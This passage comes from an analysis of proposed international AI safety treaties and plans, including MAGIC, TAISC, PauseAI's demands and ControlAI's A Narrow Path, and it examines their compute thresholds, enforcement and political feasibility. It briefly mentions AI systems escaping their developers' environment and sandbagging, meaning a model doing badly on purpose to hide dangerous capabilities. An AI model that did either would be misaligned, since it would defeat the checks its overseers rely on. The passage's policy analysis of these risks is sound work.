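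On 30 September 2025 Miotti issued a revised *Taking control* that lists him as its only author. He removed Wasil's name, Wasil's credit for the treaty, and a reference to Wasil's article on voluntary commitments, but left the argument and the numbers unchanged. The cap is still 10²⁴, although more than 30 models had passed ten times that amount by 2025, and the timetable still starts from a summit held almost two years earlier. Miotti also kept an error from the original, which warns that AGI could emerge outside the proposed consortium if the threshold is "too low" when it clearly means too high. The revision doesn't show what he would have proposed in 2025, and ControlAI had by then published a fuller plan, *A Narrow Path*.

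### MAGIC and the problem of the exempt consortium

*Taking control* exempts the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) from its cap. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) had proposed the consortium in October, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train models above the cap, which they also suggest setting at 10²⁴ FLOP.

To enforce the monopoly, governments would order cloud providers to block larger runs by anyone else. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, because the providers already track what their customers run. That may be true of companies that rent their chips, but a rule for cloud providers would miss Meta and xAI, which have their own large data centres. In the longer term, member states would also keep a directory of chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out or broke the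 rules.

MAGIC's researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and first try to build an equally capable system that was provably safe. They would slowly move on to more capable systems only if they succeeded. If they couldn't prove that the system was safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and MAGIC would share the benefits among all its members.

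The site would be as secure as a nuclear weapons laboratory, with no internet connection, and researchers who leaked information could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a large project can keep a secret, but the example is a poor one because Soviet spies inside that project passed the design of the bomb to Moscow.

A leak could be especially harmful because some of MAGIC's research would try to get the same ability out of smaller models, which should be easier to understand. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that if these methods leaked, other developers could apply them to the largest models and make them much more capable. The methods would also let anyone train more capable models under the cap, so the parties would have to lower it again. Hausenloy and colleagues also accept that one closed institution may do safety research more slowly than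 many competing groups. As a compromise, they offer a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be somewhat less secure.

One critic thought any exemption of this kind was a serious mistake. The critic argued that if the cap is low enough that everyone can be sure it is safe to go somewhat above it, governments will want to do so for their own important projects and will see no good reason to leave the work to a consortium. If the cap is high enough that nobody can be sure, the consortium can't safely go above it either, because an AI that escapes control is as dangerous in an international laboratory as at OpenAI. The critic added that people can accept a ban with no exceptions, but can't be persuaded to leave the dangerous work to a supposedly more responsible group.

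The best reply is that the risk of a training run doesn't depend on its size alone. A wide range of runs are neither certainly safe nor certainly unsafe, and their risk depends greatly on how carefully people proceed. MAGIC could spend two years studying one model before training the next because nobody else would be allowed to overtake it, whereas a company in a race couldn't easily do so. MAGIC would also start from existing capabilities that had not caused a catastrophe. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a later case for a joint project, similarly argues that a monopoly on AGI could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. It also warns that centralising the work could lead to abuse of power.

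This is a fair answer to the claim that a consortium is no safer than a company, but only if MAGIC would actually stop. Its members would be paying for it and waiting for the benefits, and Hausenloy and colleagues let MAGIC itself decide whether a model is proven safe. Nobody yet knows how to produce such a proof, so an honest consortium might do no training above the cap for many years. That should satisfy the critic, though member states might object. The reply is also a weaker answer to governments that want to exceed a low cap themselves. Hausenloy and colleagues can offer them a share of the results and the assurance that their rivals are bound too, which may satisfy small countries more easily than the United States or China.

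The treaty text does not contain the exemption. Article II has no exceptions, and none of the 14 articles mentions MAGIC. The agency in Article VI would study "highly powerful" AI systems, but the treaty does not permit it to train any above the cap. The ban arguably binds only states and not an international agency, but any party that hosted the laboratory would still have to prohibit such work on its territory. The agency could instead lift the cap, but this would lift it for everyone, and the agency would need compelling evidence that ASI is safe without having been allowed to train anything close to it.

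## Treaty demands from campaign groups

Campaigners were asking for a treaty text six months before Miotti and Wasil published theirs. On 28 April 2023, a month after Yudkowsky's article in TIME, the Campaign for AI Safety posted *Student competition for drafting a treaty on moratorium of large-scale AI capabilities* (2023), which invited law and philosophy students to turn the article into a treaty of no more than ten pages. The campaign, a small Australian association, offered AUD 5,500 in prizes. Its newsletter, *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), reported a bank balance of AUD 37.33 at the end of June.

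The campaign wanted governments to shut down large clusters of AI chips, make it a crime to develop AGI or superintelligence, and ban all use of quantum computers in AI work. *Advancing AI Safety* (2023), a notice the campaign paid for in Above the Law, also called for surveillance of certain chips and cuts in their manufacture. The treaty would last until everyone agreed that resuming large-scale research was safe and ethical, so a single government could keep it in force indefinitely.

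The brief for the Campaign for AI Safety's treaty-drafting competition set one numerical limit, a ban on training any model, or combination of models, with more than 500 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had three times as many. Neil Arven Tiozon, Jayson Corregidor and Anna Czarina Lee won with a joint entry, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*. The campaign put all the entries online and waived the copyright, so anyone drafting a real treaty could copy from them.

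### "Large-scale" without a number

The brief also asked for a general moratorium on "large-scale" research into AI capabilities and left the students to define "large-scale". A drafter could define it in words, for instance as research that requires resources available only to people with institutional backing. That definition is hard to apply to a university.

Suppose a computer science department uses its 64 H100s for one 30-day training run. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one three-hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. Whether it is illegal depends on whether a court counts the price of buying the chips or of renting them. Buying them would have cost about $2.2 million at their release price, which few private individuals can afford. Renting them for the month would cost about $46,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, which many can afford. The definition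 also doesn't specify whether the private individual is a hobbyist or a billionaire like Elon Musk.

It would also loosen over time, because cheaper chips let a private person afford larger runs and better methods make each run more powerful. Only better methods would weaken a fixed cap. But a ban defined in words can cover a research programme of thousands of small experiments, none of which comes near a cap.

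### The open letter and TAISC

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, a group led by Tolga Bilge, a forecaster and mathematics student, published an open letter calling for an AI safety treaty. PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) lists the best-known signatories, including Yoshua Bengio; Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI governance expert who had recently briefed the UN Security Council; and Luke Muehlhauser, a board member of Anthropic.

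The letter is short, but it has more to offer governments than the earlier calls for a pause. It suggests four parts for the treaty:

- **A limit on the compute used to train any one model**, with a procedure for lowering it as methods improve. Each government gives up larger models and in return its rivals give them up too. Without the procedure, this assurance would weaken every year.
- **A joint safety laboratory**, which the letter compares to CERN, the European particle physics centre. Members would share researchers, equipment and results. This is worth most to countries that couldn't afford such work alone, and least to the United States and China.
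- **Access to safe models through an interface**, so that people send requests to a model running on somebody else's computers. A country could use good AI without training its own, which removes one reason to race.
- **A commission to monitor compliance**, like the IAEA. The promise that rivals have stopped is worth little unless somebody checks.

Shared access is the cleverest of these, but users would depend on whoever runs the servers. A government that fears losing access in a crisis would still want its own model. The letter doesn't cover who would run the interface or whether the operator could refuse a member.

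The signatories may not have agreed on what the compute limit meant. The press release describes a cap on how much computation developers can use. In an accompanying comment, Bengio said companies building systems above some level of compute should have to show that those systems are safe, which is closer to a licensing threshold. The letter gave no figure, so people who held either view could sign it.

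Bilge was also the lead author of the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), the blueprint that Miotti and Wasil credited. TAISC does set numerical compute thresholds, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) describe in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and even the laboratory could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission would oversee the treaty.

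The upper limit on TAISC's laboratory is an improvement on MAGIC, which could train models of any size if it judged them safe. The laboratory could go only slightly past GPT-4, which reduces the danger that an exempt institution will build what everyone else has promised not to. Scholefield and colleagues still reject the exemption and would apply the same rules to an international institute as to a company.

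The lower limit of 10²³ FLOP is strict, since the university's 64 chips would reach it in about 45 days, for about $70,000 in rent. The laboratory could use 250 times as much compute as anyone outside it, but if methods improved threefold a year and the limits stayed fixed, outsiders could match what was originally possible at the laboratory's ceiling in about five years. Cutting both limits threefold each year would prevent this, but after three years the lower limit would be 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in three and a half months.

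### PauseAI's proposal

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, publishes its treaty demand on a web page that it revises from time to time. In the 9 October 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) called for a summit to produce a treaty for every UN member state to sign. An agency similar to the IAEA would approve large training runs and, separately, the release of the resulting models. Developers could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. Narrow tools, such as software that finds cancer in scans, would stay legal.

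PauseAI (2025) revised the demand four months later:

| | October 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What to pause | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training of the most powerful general AI systems, temporarily |
| Parameters | More than 10¹² | No change |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | No change |
| Capability | Expected to exceed GPT-4 | Expected to exceed 86% on the MMLU test |
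| Treaty process | Summit, then signature by all UN members | A new, faster process that no single country can veto |

PauseAI's proposed pause would cover any model that meets one of the three tests. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice the FLOP limit, so under the 2024 wording a company that repeated that training would have been building something "more powerful than GPT-4". The 2025 wording removes this inconsistency. Its capability test uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so PauseAI kept the capability threshold almost exactly where it was but made it measurable.

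The exam score catches models that the other two tests miss. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, a third of PauseAI's limit. V3 scored 88.5% on the exam. Neither version has a schedule for lowering the FLOP limit, so the score works as a rough correction for algorithmic progress.

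The agency has to approve a training run before it starts, when nobody knows how the model will score on the test. As Scholefield and colleagues point out, PauseAI itself accepts that capabilities are hard to predict and that the test may be hard to enforce. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test.

PauseAI suggests a much lower threshold for needing any approval from the agency, such as 1 billion parameters. A server with eight H100s could train a model of that size on a trillion tokens in about three weeks. If negotiators kept this figure, the agency would spend much of its time on applications from universities and start-ups.

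### Lifting the pause

PauseAI would allow training above the limits only if developers can guarantee safety and the technology is under strong democratic control. It wants democratic control because it thinks superintelligence is too powerful for one company or country to control. It accepts that the safety problem may have no solution, in which case the ban would be permanent.

PauseAI's proposal doesn't say what evidence would amount to a guarantee of safety, and neither do Miotti and Wasil. The agency PauseAI proposes would have people attack each model to find harmful behaviour and would test it for dangerous capabilities before release, but PauseAI warns against relying on such tests alone.

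By April 2026 PauseAI had named the agency the AI Safety Agency and added a safeguard for systems that meet the safety standard. "A sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" could veto the release of a superhuman system, even if it is safe, over the instructions its operators give it or the values they train into it (PauseAI, 2026).

This gives smaller countries a good reason to join, since otherwise they would have no say over what the United States or China builds. But the effect depends on the size of the coalition and how votes are counted, which PauseAI leaves to the negotiators. If a third of UN members were enough, 65 countries with almost no AI industry could block the two that have most of it, and those two might prefer to stay out. If votes depended on economic output, the United States and China could block everybody else.

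### A treaty that no country can veto

PauseAI wants a new way of making treaties because it considers the old one too slow. Three AI summits had produced nothing binding by February 2025, and the group thinks there may not be years to spare. It wants a quick process that includes both the United States and China, has the support of all countries and that no single country can block.

A UN conference negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons in less than four months and adopted it by 122 votes to one, so the single opponent, the Netherlands, could not block it. But the nuclear powers did not take part. States can adopt a treaty text over a country's objection, though they can't bind that country if it refuses to ratify. If a treaty is worthless without the United States and China, each of them can in practice veto it, whatever the voting rules. A faster process would help most if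 both already wanted an agreement and some third country was holding it up.

PauseAI also wants the United States, or even California, to pause immediately, but it accepts that countries won't give up their competitive advantage for long if others don't. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. It proposes economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force against countries that break the treaty. It also disputes the common assumption that China would refuse to pause.

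### Limits on chips and research

PauseAI expects that training a dangerous model will eventually become cheap, at which point a compute limit would stop working. Heim and Koessler put the cost of renting enough chips for 10²⁵ FLOP at $7 million. If training methods become three times as efficient each year and the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, an equally capable model would cost about $7,000 to train five years later and take only about 4 × 10²² FLOP, far below PauseAI's limit.

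PauseAI therefore wants governments to consider limits on progress in chip design and manufacturing, including new kinds of computer such as photonic and quantum machines. It also wants them to consider restricting the publication of better training methods and of techniques that improve the performance of finished models. In 2024 it compared these publication restrictions to the ban on illegal pornography. By 2026 it was using a more apt comparison, biosecurity, where it says limits on publishing dangerous research have worked quite well.

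The publication limit could backfire, because companies could keep using unpublished methods without regulators or safety researchers knowing about them. Dalrymple's board has the same weakness. A duty to report discoveries to the agency in confidence would avoid this problem, but PauseAI doesn't propose one.

### What the demands leave to negotiators

A treaty like the one PauseAI demands would make training above its compute limits illegal until someone shows that it is safe. An international agency, not the developer's own government, would decide whether the training is safe. PauseAI's limits are approximate, and negotiators could change 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ without abandoning the basic proposal.

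The 2024 and 2025 versions of PauseAI's proposal leave out almost all other treaty terms. They have no rule for models that already exceed the limits and no procedure for changing those limits. They also don't specify how many ratifications bring the treaty into force, how a party could leave, or what compute counts towards 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil's earlier proposal covered entry into force and withdrawal. PauseAI lists many possible verification methods, from tracking chips and monitoring electricity use to rewarding whistleblowers, but doesn't specify which ones states must accept. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), including Meindertsma, later worked on that problem.

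Even people who share the campaigners' fears have criticized this vagueness. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help. Most of them accepted that a successful pause would ban models trained with more than roughly GPT-4's compute. PauseAI's limits are close to that.

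In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, a discussion started by Eevee (2024), Marcus Abramovitch argued that almost any regulation slows AI down, and that rules such as chip registers and mandatory testing also bring other benefits, while a pause alone does not. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but the proposal already includes chip tracking, testing before release and legal liability for developers. His other objection, that governments are extremely unlikely to pause for any meaningful time, is harder to answer.

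### Would it hold?

One reader of *Is Pausing AI Possible* objected to the word "pause" because they thought a strictly enforced compute threshold would only make AI progress two to four times slower. Developers would keep finding better methods and would train models across scattered computers. With compute growing fourfold a year and methods improving threefold, a fixed cap would make progress about 2.3 times slower, near the lower end of this range. A limit that falls every year, as Bilge's letter proposes, would slow it much more. Tan adds that the demand dates from a time when progress came mainly from larger training runs.

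Nora Belrose had the opposite worry, that progress would be too fast once the pause ended. If chips kept doubling in value for money every two and a half years, they would be 16 times better after ten years and 256 times better after twenty, and developers could use all of that improvement at once. PauseAI calls this a serious concern, though it sees strong arguments that such a jump is unlikely, and it proposes pausing chip improvements too. That would prevent the 16-fold gain, but better methods are the larger problem. If methods improved threefold a year, the gain after ten years would be about 59,000-fold. A pause would surely reduce that figure, but nobody knows by how much, and PauseAI's limits on publication wouldn't stop companies from saving up methods in private. Dalrymple's slowly rising thresholds are a better answer to Belrose, but they would not stop development.

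Both objections depend on the limits holding. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* argues that they would, because governments can track chips as they track nuclear material. But some secret development is likely, and the important question is how large a secret project could get.

*Is a pause enforceable*, which summarises a July 2026 paper, estimates that inspectors could probably find hidden capacity of more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was actively concealing it. A hidden cluster of that size could do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. In the same time, a secret project would need about 3,200 chips to reach PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and 32 to reach TAISC's limit of 10²³. So a state could probably break either limit in secret, though it could not train anything near the size of Grok 4. The strict limits in these texts would constrain companies that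 work openly much more than secret state projects. More capacity could go undetected if the state hid its chips well, and less if inspectors had complete sales records.

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which also appeared in TIME, objects that many people don't find a global pause acceptable. PauseAI replies that the public does, and cites polls in which more than 60% support a treaty banning AGI. The polls are evidence that a government could sign such a treaty without losing votes, but weaker evidence that it would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, or that either of the two countries PauseAI calls crucial would act first.

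## ControlAI's A Narrow Path

Andrea Miotti and Tolga Bilge, who had each led a treaty draft in 2023, worked together on *A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024 by ControlAI, which Miotti founded and directs. Assuming the danger is real, Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and colleagues (2024) asked how to prevent extinction by AI for at least 20 years without one country imposing its solution on the rest.

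A Narrow Path is a three-phase programme for governments, not a treaty text. In Phase 0, Safety, countries immediately pass laws and set up regulators to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. In Phase 1, Stability, they create international institutions so that rivalry between states or a rogue project can't undo those laws. In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers work out how to build powerful AI that people can control.

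Miotti's 2023 treaty relied on a FLOP figure, backed by a ban on AGI and ASI that had no test behind it. Phase 0 also bans ASI and uses compute thresholds, in the form of a licensing system, but it adds rules about the steps that ControlAI thinks would lead to ASI:

- no AI may improve other AIs
- no AI may be able to escape the environment in which its developer runs it
- AI systems must be bounded and predictable
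- models above a certain size need a licence

National regulators would enforce the rules, companies would have to police themselves as well, and a treaty would bind the governments.

### Why 20 years

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti calls the 20-year figure a forcing function, because policy proposals are often too vague to check and a number lets people ask whether a set of measures would hold for that long. Miotti also thinks governments need about that much time to build new institutions and a new science, because people badly underestimate how long big projects take. The 20 years are a minimum. Miotti agrees with the interviewer that nobody should build ASI until the problem of controlling it is solved, however long that takes.

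ControlAI expects ASI in three to 15 years. The lower figure roughly matches a forecast by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The higher figure assumes that larger training runs stop producing gains and developers have to rely on better algorithms and other advances. On this estimate, better methods could lead to ASI by year 15 even with a limit on compute, so ControlAI needs its other rules to meet its 20-year target.

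Some of the footnotes supporting the case for urgency in *A Narrow Path* are weak. One reader who checked the factual claims in the introduction judged about half of them accurate. The paper cites an article about ChatGPT scoring 155 on an IQ test in March 2023 as evidence that people can create AI to rival humanity. The reader thought people probably can create such AI anyway, and found decent support for the claim that many scientists and company leaders accept the risk of extinction.

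### Found systems

The ban on AIs improving AIs is meant to keep capabilities from rising faster than a regulator could adjust any threshold. This could happen if an AI can do the research that produces a better AI, because each generation could speed up the next.

Taken literally, though, the ban would prohibit all training, because the program that adjusts a model's parameters is software that improves an AI. ControlAI avoids this by applying the ban only to "found systems", meaning AI systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, and not to AIs or other code that people write themselves. Engineers write a language model's training procedure, but the procedure finds the parameters, and nobody can read them and see what the model will do.

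| System | Where its behaviour comes from | Found system? | May a developer use it to improve an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot such as ChatGPT | Training sets its parameters | Yes | No |
| A spam filter fitted to old emails | The fitting procedure sets its weights | Yes | No |
| A tax calculator | Programmers type in the rules | No | Yes |
| The program that trains a chatbot | Engineers write it | No | Yes |
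| A training program that a chatbot wrote | The chatbot's output | Unclear | Unclear |

The last row needs its own rule because no person wrote the program and no optimisation procedure found it directly. If the program counted as hand-written, a company could have its chatbot write better training programs and use them freely, which ControlAI wants to prevent. A regulator would have to treat the chatbot's help as the violation.

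When ControlAI posted the plan on LessWrong, one commenter doubted that it should include the ban. They thought the ban would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful, and that it added little protection against most of the dangers. They preferred a less burdensome plan that kept the other conditions and dealt with problems as they appeared. ControlAI replied that the definition of found systems excludes most harmless software and affects only a very small subset of AI activity. The commenter answered that the ban would still be fairly onerous, because nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, runs on parameters found by optimisation.

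The objection is correct that the term "found system" covers almost every AI product people now pay for. But the ban applies to what a developer does with a found system, so a company could still sell a chatbot that helps people write letters or diagnose a car fault. Most of the cost would fall on AI developers.

The ban would greatly burden AI developers, who use chatbots to write code for the next model, filter its training data and grade its answers. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. The second model is a found system, so a strict regulator would have to forbid the technique that made chatbots polite and helpful. Miotti would not much regret losing it. He compares it to training an animal you don't understand with treats and a stick, because it doesn't reveal how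 the model represents what it has learned or how it will behave in new situations.

A strict ban would also prohibit distillation, since the stronger model's outputs improve the new one. This would close the gap in the European Commission's counting method without requiring Dalrymple's difficult accounting of every ancestor model. A regulator would need to establish only that a company had trained on another model's outputs, though this is still hard because so much text on the web comes from chatbots.

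The alternative to ControlAI's ban is to wait for warning signs. IFP, an American think tank, proposes identifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute to new applications or to making the research safer. This would be much less burdensome than the ban and leave ordinary coding assistants alone. But somebody has to choose the thresholds, and according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. ControlAI's ban doesn't depend on spotting the right moment, which is a large advantage if self-improvement would be fast once it started. If it would be gradual, most of the ban's burden would add little safety.

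### Escape and predictability

A system escapes its environment when it gets out of the computers or networks its developer has confined it to, for instance by breaking into another machine. ControlAI wants to prohibit systems that can do this, so a developer could break the rule with a model that had never tried to escape. Companies that sell AI for finding security flaws would be the most at risk of breaking the rule, since finding flaws and escaping require overlapping skills.

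Rules about AI capabilities require tests, and tests of AI systems are unreliable. Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, held one in June 2025 to red-team the plan, or look for weaknesses in it. Gideon Daniel Giftson's entry reviewed all six Phase 0 policies and found that those about capabilities lacked technical soundness, according to the abstract reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*. A reviewer noted the problem of sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, so a model that hides its hacking skills would pass.

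The requirement that systems be bounded and predictable is the strictest of the four. Before deploying a system, a company would have to present a valid safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe for its intended use. A narrow tool for reading X-rays might pass, because a hospital can list what the tool does and check its results.

A general chatbot probably could not meet the safety case requirement. Miotti argues that even developers who know the scaling laws well can't predict the size at which a model will match a human programmer or start to persuade people. If Miotti is right, nobody could honestly write a safety case for a much larger general model, and the requirement amounts to a ban until the science improves. Nobody knew how to meet the "affirmative evidence" standard in *Taking control* either.

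Miotti nevertheless expects AI to change society a great deal during the 20 years. He told the Future of Life Institute that, at current rates, most labour would be automated even without ASI. This is hard to reconcile with Phase 0, because an AI that could do most jobs could presumably also do much of an AI researcher's job. If such systems are illegal, automation will go more slowly than Miotti says. If they are legal, the regulator must rely on owners to obey a rule against using them for AI research, which is far harder to police than a large training run.

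### Licences, shutdowns and the regulator's powers

A Narrow Path uses compute in its licensing system. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti, Bilge and their co-authors preferred training compute to the number of parameters because compute is easier to monitor. They mentioned future work on the options and were more hopeful about the amount and quality of training data, though Heim and Koessler say nobody has an objective way to measure either.

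Miotti considers compute the best available proxy for intelligence, but not one to rely on. He gives two examples of progress that it misses. DeepMind's Chinchilla research showed developers how to get much better performance from the same amount of compute by dividing it better between model size and training data. OpenAI's o1 model, released a month before the plan, gets better answers by using more compute on each answer after training has finished. Miotti concludes that governments need several kinds of rule at once.

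A Narrow Path would require cloud providers to check who their customers are, report on them and be able to shut down their work. One commenter worried that providers would hesitate to shut down a customer because they would lose money and anger a client, and suggested giving that power to the regulator, whom companies could sue if it acted needlessly. The commenter then realised that ControlAI may already have intended this. The plan also relies on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into chips that could let someone else check or limit what the chips do. The providers' shutdown power might be a stopgap until those mechanisms are common.

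The suggestion is sensible either way, and compensation for a mistaken halt in training need not be large. Developers regularly save copies of a model during a run and can resume from the last one. At Heim and Koessler's prices, stopping a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP for a day would waste about $800,000 in chip rental. Switching off a product that millions of people use would cost far more.

The regulator's other powers increase in severity:

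- It could stop a training run or an entire project.
- It could revoke a company's licence permanently.
- Whole teams could lose their jobs, and individuals could face prosecution.
- In extreme cases it could dissolve the company and auction its assets.

Miotti and Wasil's treaty required only "appropriate measures", so the penalty of dissolution in A Narrow Path is a big step towards a rule that a rich company would fear. Such a company might accept a fine in exchange for a decisive lead over competitors, but dissolution would take that lead away. An auction of its assets would have to exclude the offending model, or a rival could buy it.

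Giftson considered the licensing system inequitable. The worry is reasonable, because preparing a safety case would add little to the budget of a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model but could be too expensive for a university or a company in a poorer country. A high compute threshold would exempt most of these smaller developers, while a low one would cover more of the danger but also more developers who aren't causing it.

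The interviewer objected more broadly that controlling what everyone on Earth may build is too authoritarian. Miotti answered that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard, and that most people are glad of this ban. But almost everyone uses computer chips, whereas few people want to handle enriched uranium. The comparison holds while dangerous training needs tens of thousands of chips, which only large organisations own. It weakens as that number falls, because the regulator would then have to monitor small companies and eventually private individuals.

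### Models that already exist

Whether a system is "found" depends on how its developers made it, not when. The ban therefore also applies to models trained before the law took effect, so a company would break it by using GPT-4 to improve GPT-4's successor. This is better than a pure compute cap, which limits new training runs but doesn't stop a finished model from generating data and code for other models indefinitely.

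The safety case requirement is harder to apply to existing models. If a regulator demanded one for every general chatbot already on sale, most would have to be withdrawn, which would be a great loss to their users. If it exempted them, companies would have a strong reason to release as many models as possible before the law took effect.

These powers mostly would not work on open-weight models, and neither would the 2023 treaty's kill switch. The regulator could still prosecute someone who used an open-weight model to train a better one, but only if it could find them.

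### Better methods and the 20-year target

Another commenter, who had written their own plan, thought the main weakness was instead that regulators can watch large data centres but this does little to block better algorithms, since a researcher can think of one anywhere and test it on a modest number of chips.

ControlAI's answer to algorithmic progress is a ban on AIs improving AIs, which would leave the work to people. But progress was already fast when AI did little of the research. Ho and colleagues estimate a roughly threefold gain each year from 2012 to 2023. A perfectly enforced ban might therefore return algorithmic progress to its old pace, but wouldn't stop it.

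If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion over 20 years. Training that took 10²⁵ FLOP at the start would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ at the end, or some seven seconds on one H100 at 40% utilisation. Progress would surely run into limits before then. But even the slowest rate in Ho and colleagues' confidence interval gives a factor of about 145,000. A single H100 could then reach the same capability in two days, and no regulator could license training on that scale.

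The licensing threshold could fall along with the compute needed to reach a given capability, but this would only shift the problem to smaller developers, who would then need licences. A fixed threshold would also cover more of them over time, because chips get cheaper. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, renting the chips for 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $27,000 in 2044, compared with $7 million in 2024.

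The best argument for ControlAI's target is that limits on large runs would slow the search for better methods. If *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right that many improvements help mainly at large scale, the gains over 20 years would be much smaller than calculated here. The target would still be a gamble on how fast people can improve algorithms with small experiments. Giftson, whose entry called for a moratorium on general AI and oversight of chips from the factory onwards, admitted that even these measures could not guarantee 20 years without ASI.

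### From national law to GUARD

Phase 0 begins with national measures because they are the quickest, but they can't last on their own. Miotti argues that even if one company learned to control ASI, others could still deploy an uncontrolled one, and that even if every company in one country adopted the solution, a company elsewhere might not. Each government would also be tempted to relax its rules if its rivals had none. Phase 1 is meant to remove that temptation through an international oversight system that benefits every member.

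*A Narrow Path* centres on GUARD, a proposed international research body that succeeds MAGIC from the 2023 papers. Countries would pool their most advanced AI work there and prohibit competitors. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes the plan as centralised and based on prohibitions, with all frontier development in one international entity. He endorses it but thinks it would take more political will than his own proposal.

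One commenter thought companies might accept GUARD more readily if it sold shares and subscriptions, as they do. That would also make it less dependent on governments, which might stop contributing in a budget crisis. But investors would want GUARD to release stronger products every year, which would push it to cut corners even without competitors. Removing that commercial pressure is one of the main reasons for having a joint body, so the suggestion would probably do more harm than good.

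Countries that stay out are a serious problem for any plan with a 20-year target, because one of them could build ASI while the others kept the rules. ControlAI has always aimed to cover these countries. In its later *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, it insists that no one may build superintelligence, including American companies and China. Giving governments a reason to join is harder. Giftson thought the incentives were too weak, and the reviewer agreed that this was a flaw in the treaty system set out in Phase 0.

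Small countries have the most to gain, as they did from the joint laboratories in the earlier drafts. The United States would be handing its companies' lead to GUARD, and would do so only if its leaders thought that even winning the race for ASI would be too dangerous.

### A science of intelligence

By Phase 2, if the earlier phases have succeeded, nobody is building artificial superintelligence (ASI) and the international system is stable. Researchers would then develop a way to measure intelligence, which ControlAI calls a metrology of intelligence, and methods for designing AI that is safe from the start. The goal is transformative AI, meaning tools that are powerful enough to end diseases and extreme poverty but remain under human control. One reader wanted a further phase to increase human intelligence.

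Miotti compares measuring intelligence to measuring temperature. People knew that fire was hotter than ice long before they had thermometers, and today they sense that a mouse is more intelligent than a flower but can't say by how much. With a proper scale, developers could predict a system's abilities before building it, and governments could limit intelligence directly instead of using FLOP as a stand-in.

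A scale for intelligence like the one for temperature would solve the central problem of every compute cap, but intelligence, unlike temperature, may not be a single quantity. GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but usually got sums with long numbers wrong. A scale that averaged such abilities might give a low score to a system that was harmless in most respects but excellent at designing viruses. Regulators would probably need many scales, and would have to know in advance which ones mattered.

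### Would it work in China?

Another entry in the Apart Research competition assessed how well Phase 0 fits China's political system. The critic, who wants a treaty to succeed, thinks four of ControlAI's assumptions don't hold there.

ControlAI wants national regulators to have "adequate independence from political decision-making". One critic argues that regulators in China face pressure from central government, local government and industry, and that enforcement often comes in campaigns that follow the Party's priorities. A regulator might begin honestly, then overlook some under-reporting, and end up tolerating a project it was supposed to stop. The critic cites failed attempts to regulate electricity independently in the early 2000s and the troubled 2020 share sale of the financial company Ant Group.

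The proposed remedy is to ask for competence and results that outsiders can verify, rather than independence. The model is China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside two Chinese agencies, both within Party-led ministries. It is a good model for cooperation between inspectors and officials but a weak one for catching violations, because China is one of the five nuclear powers under the NPT and the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites it has offered. Inspectors under an AI treaty would need access to sites that a government would rather not show.

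Dependence on politics is also not just a Chinese weakness, as Trump's revocation of the American reporting rule showed.

The critic's second concern is local officials, whose careers depend on growth and investment, both of which a successful AI company brings. Between 2013 and 2017, while Beijing was trying to clean up the air, officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. This changed when the central government sent its own inspectors, bypassing the local authorities. The critic would have an AI treaty do something similar, with foreign experts offering equipment and training as "technical support". This would let the experts see what is going on without telling a government that its local officials can't be trusted.

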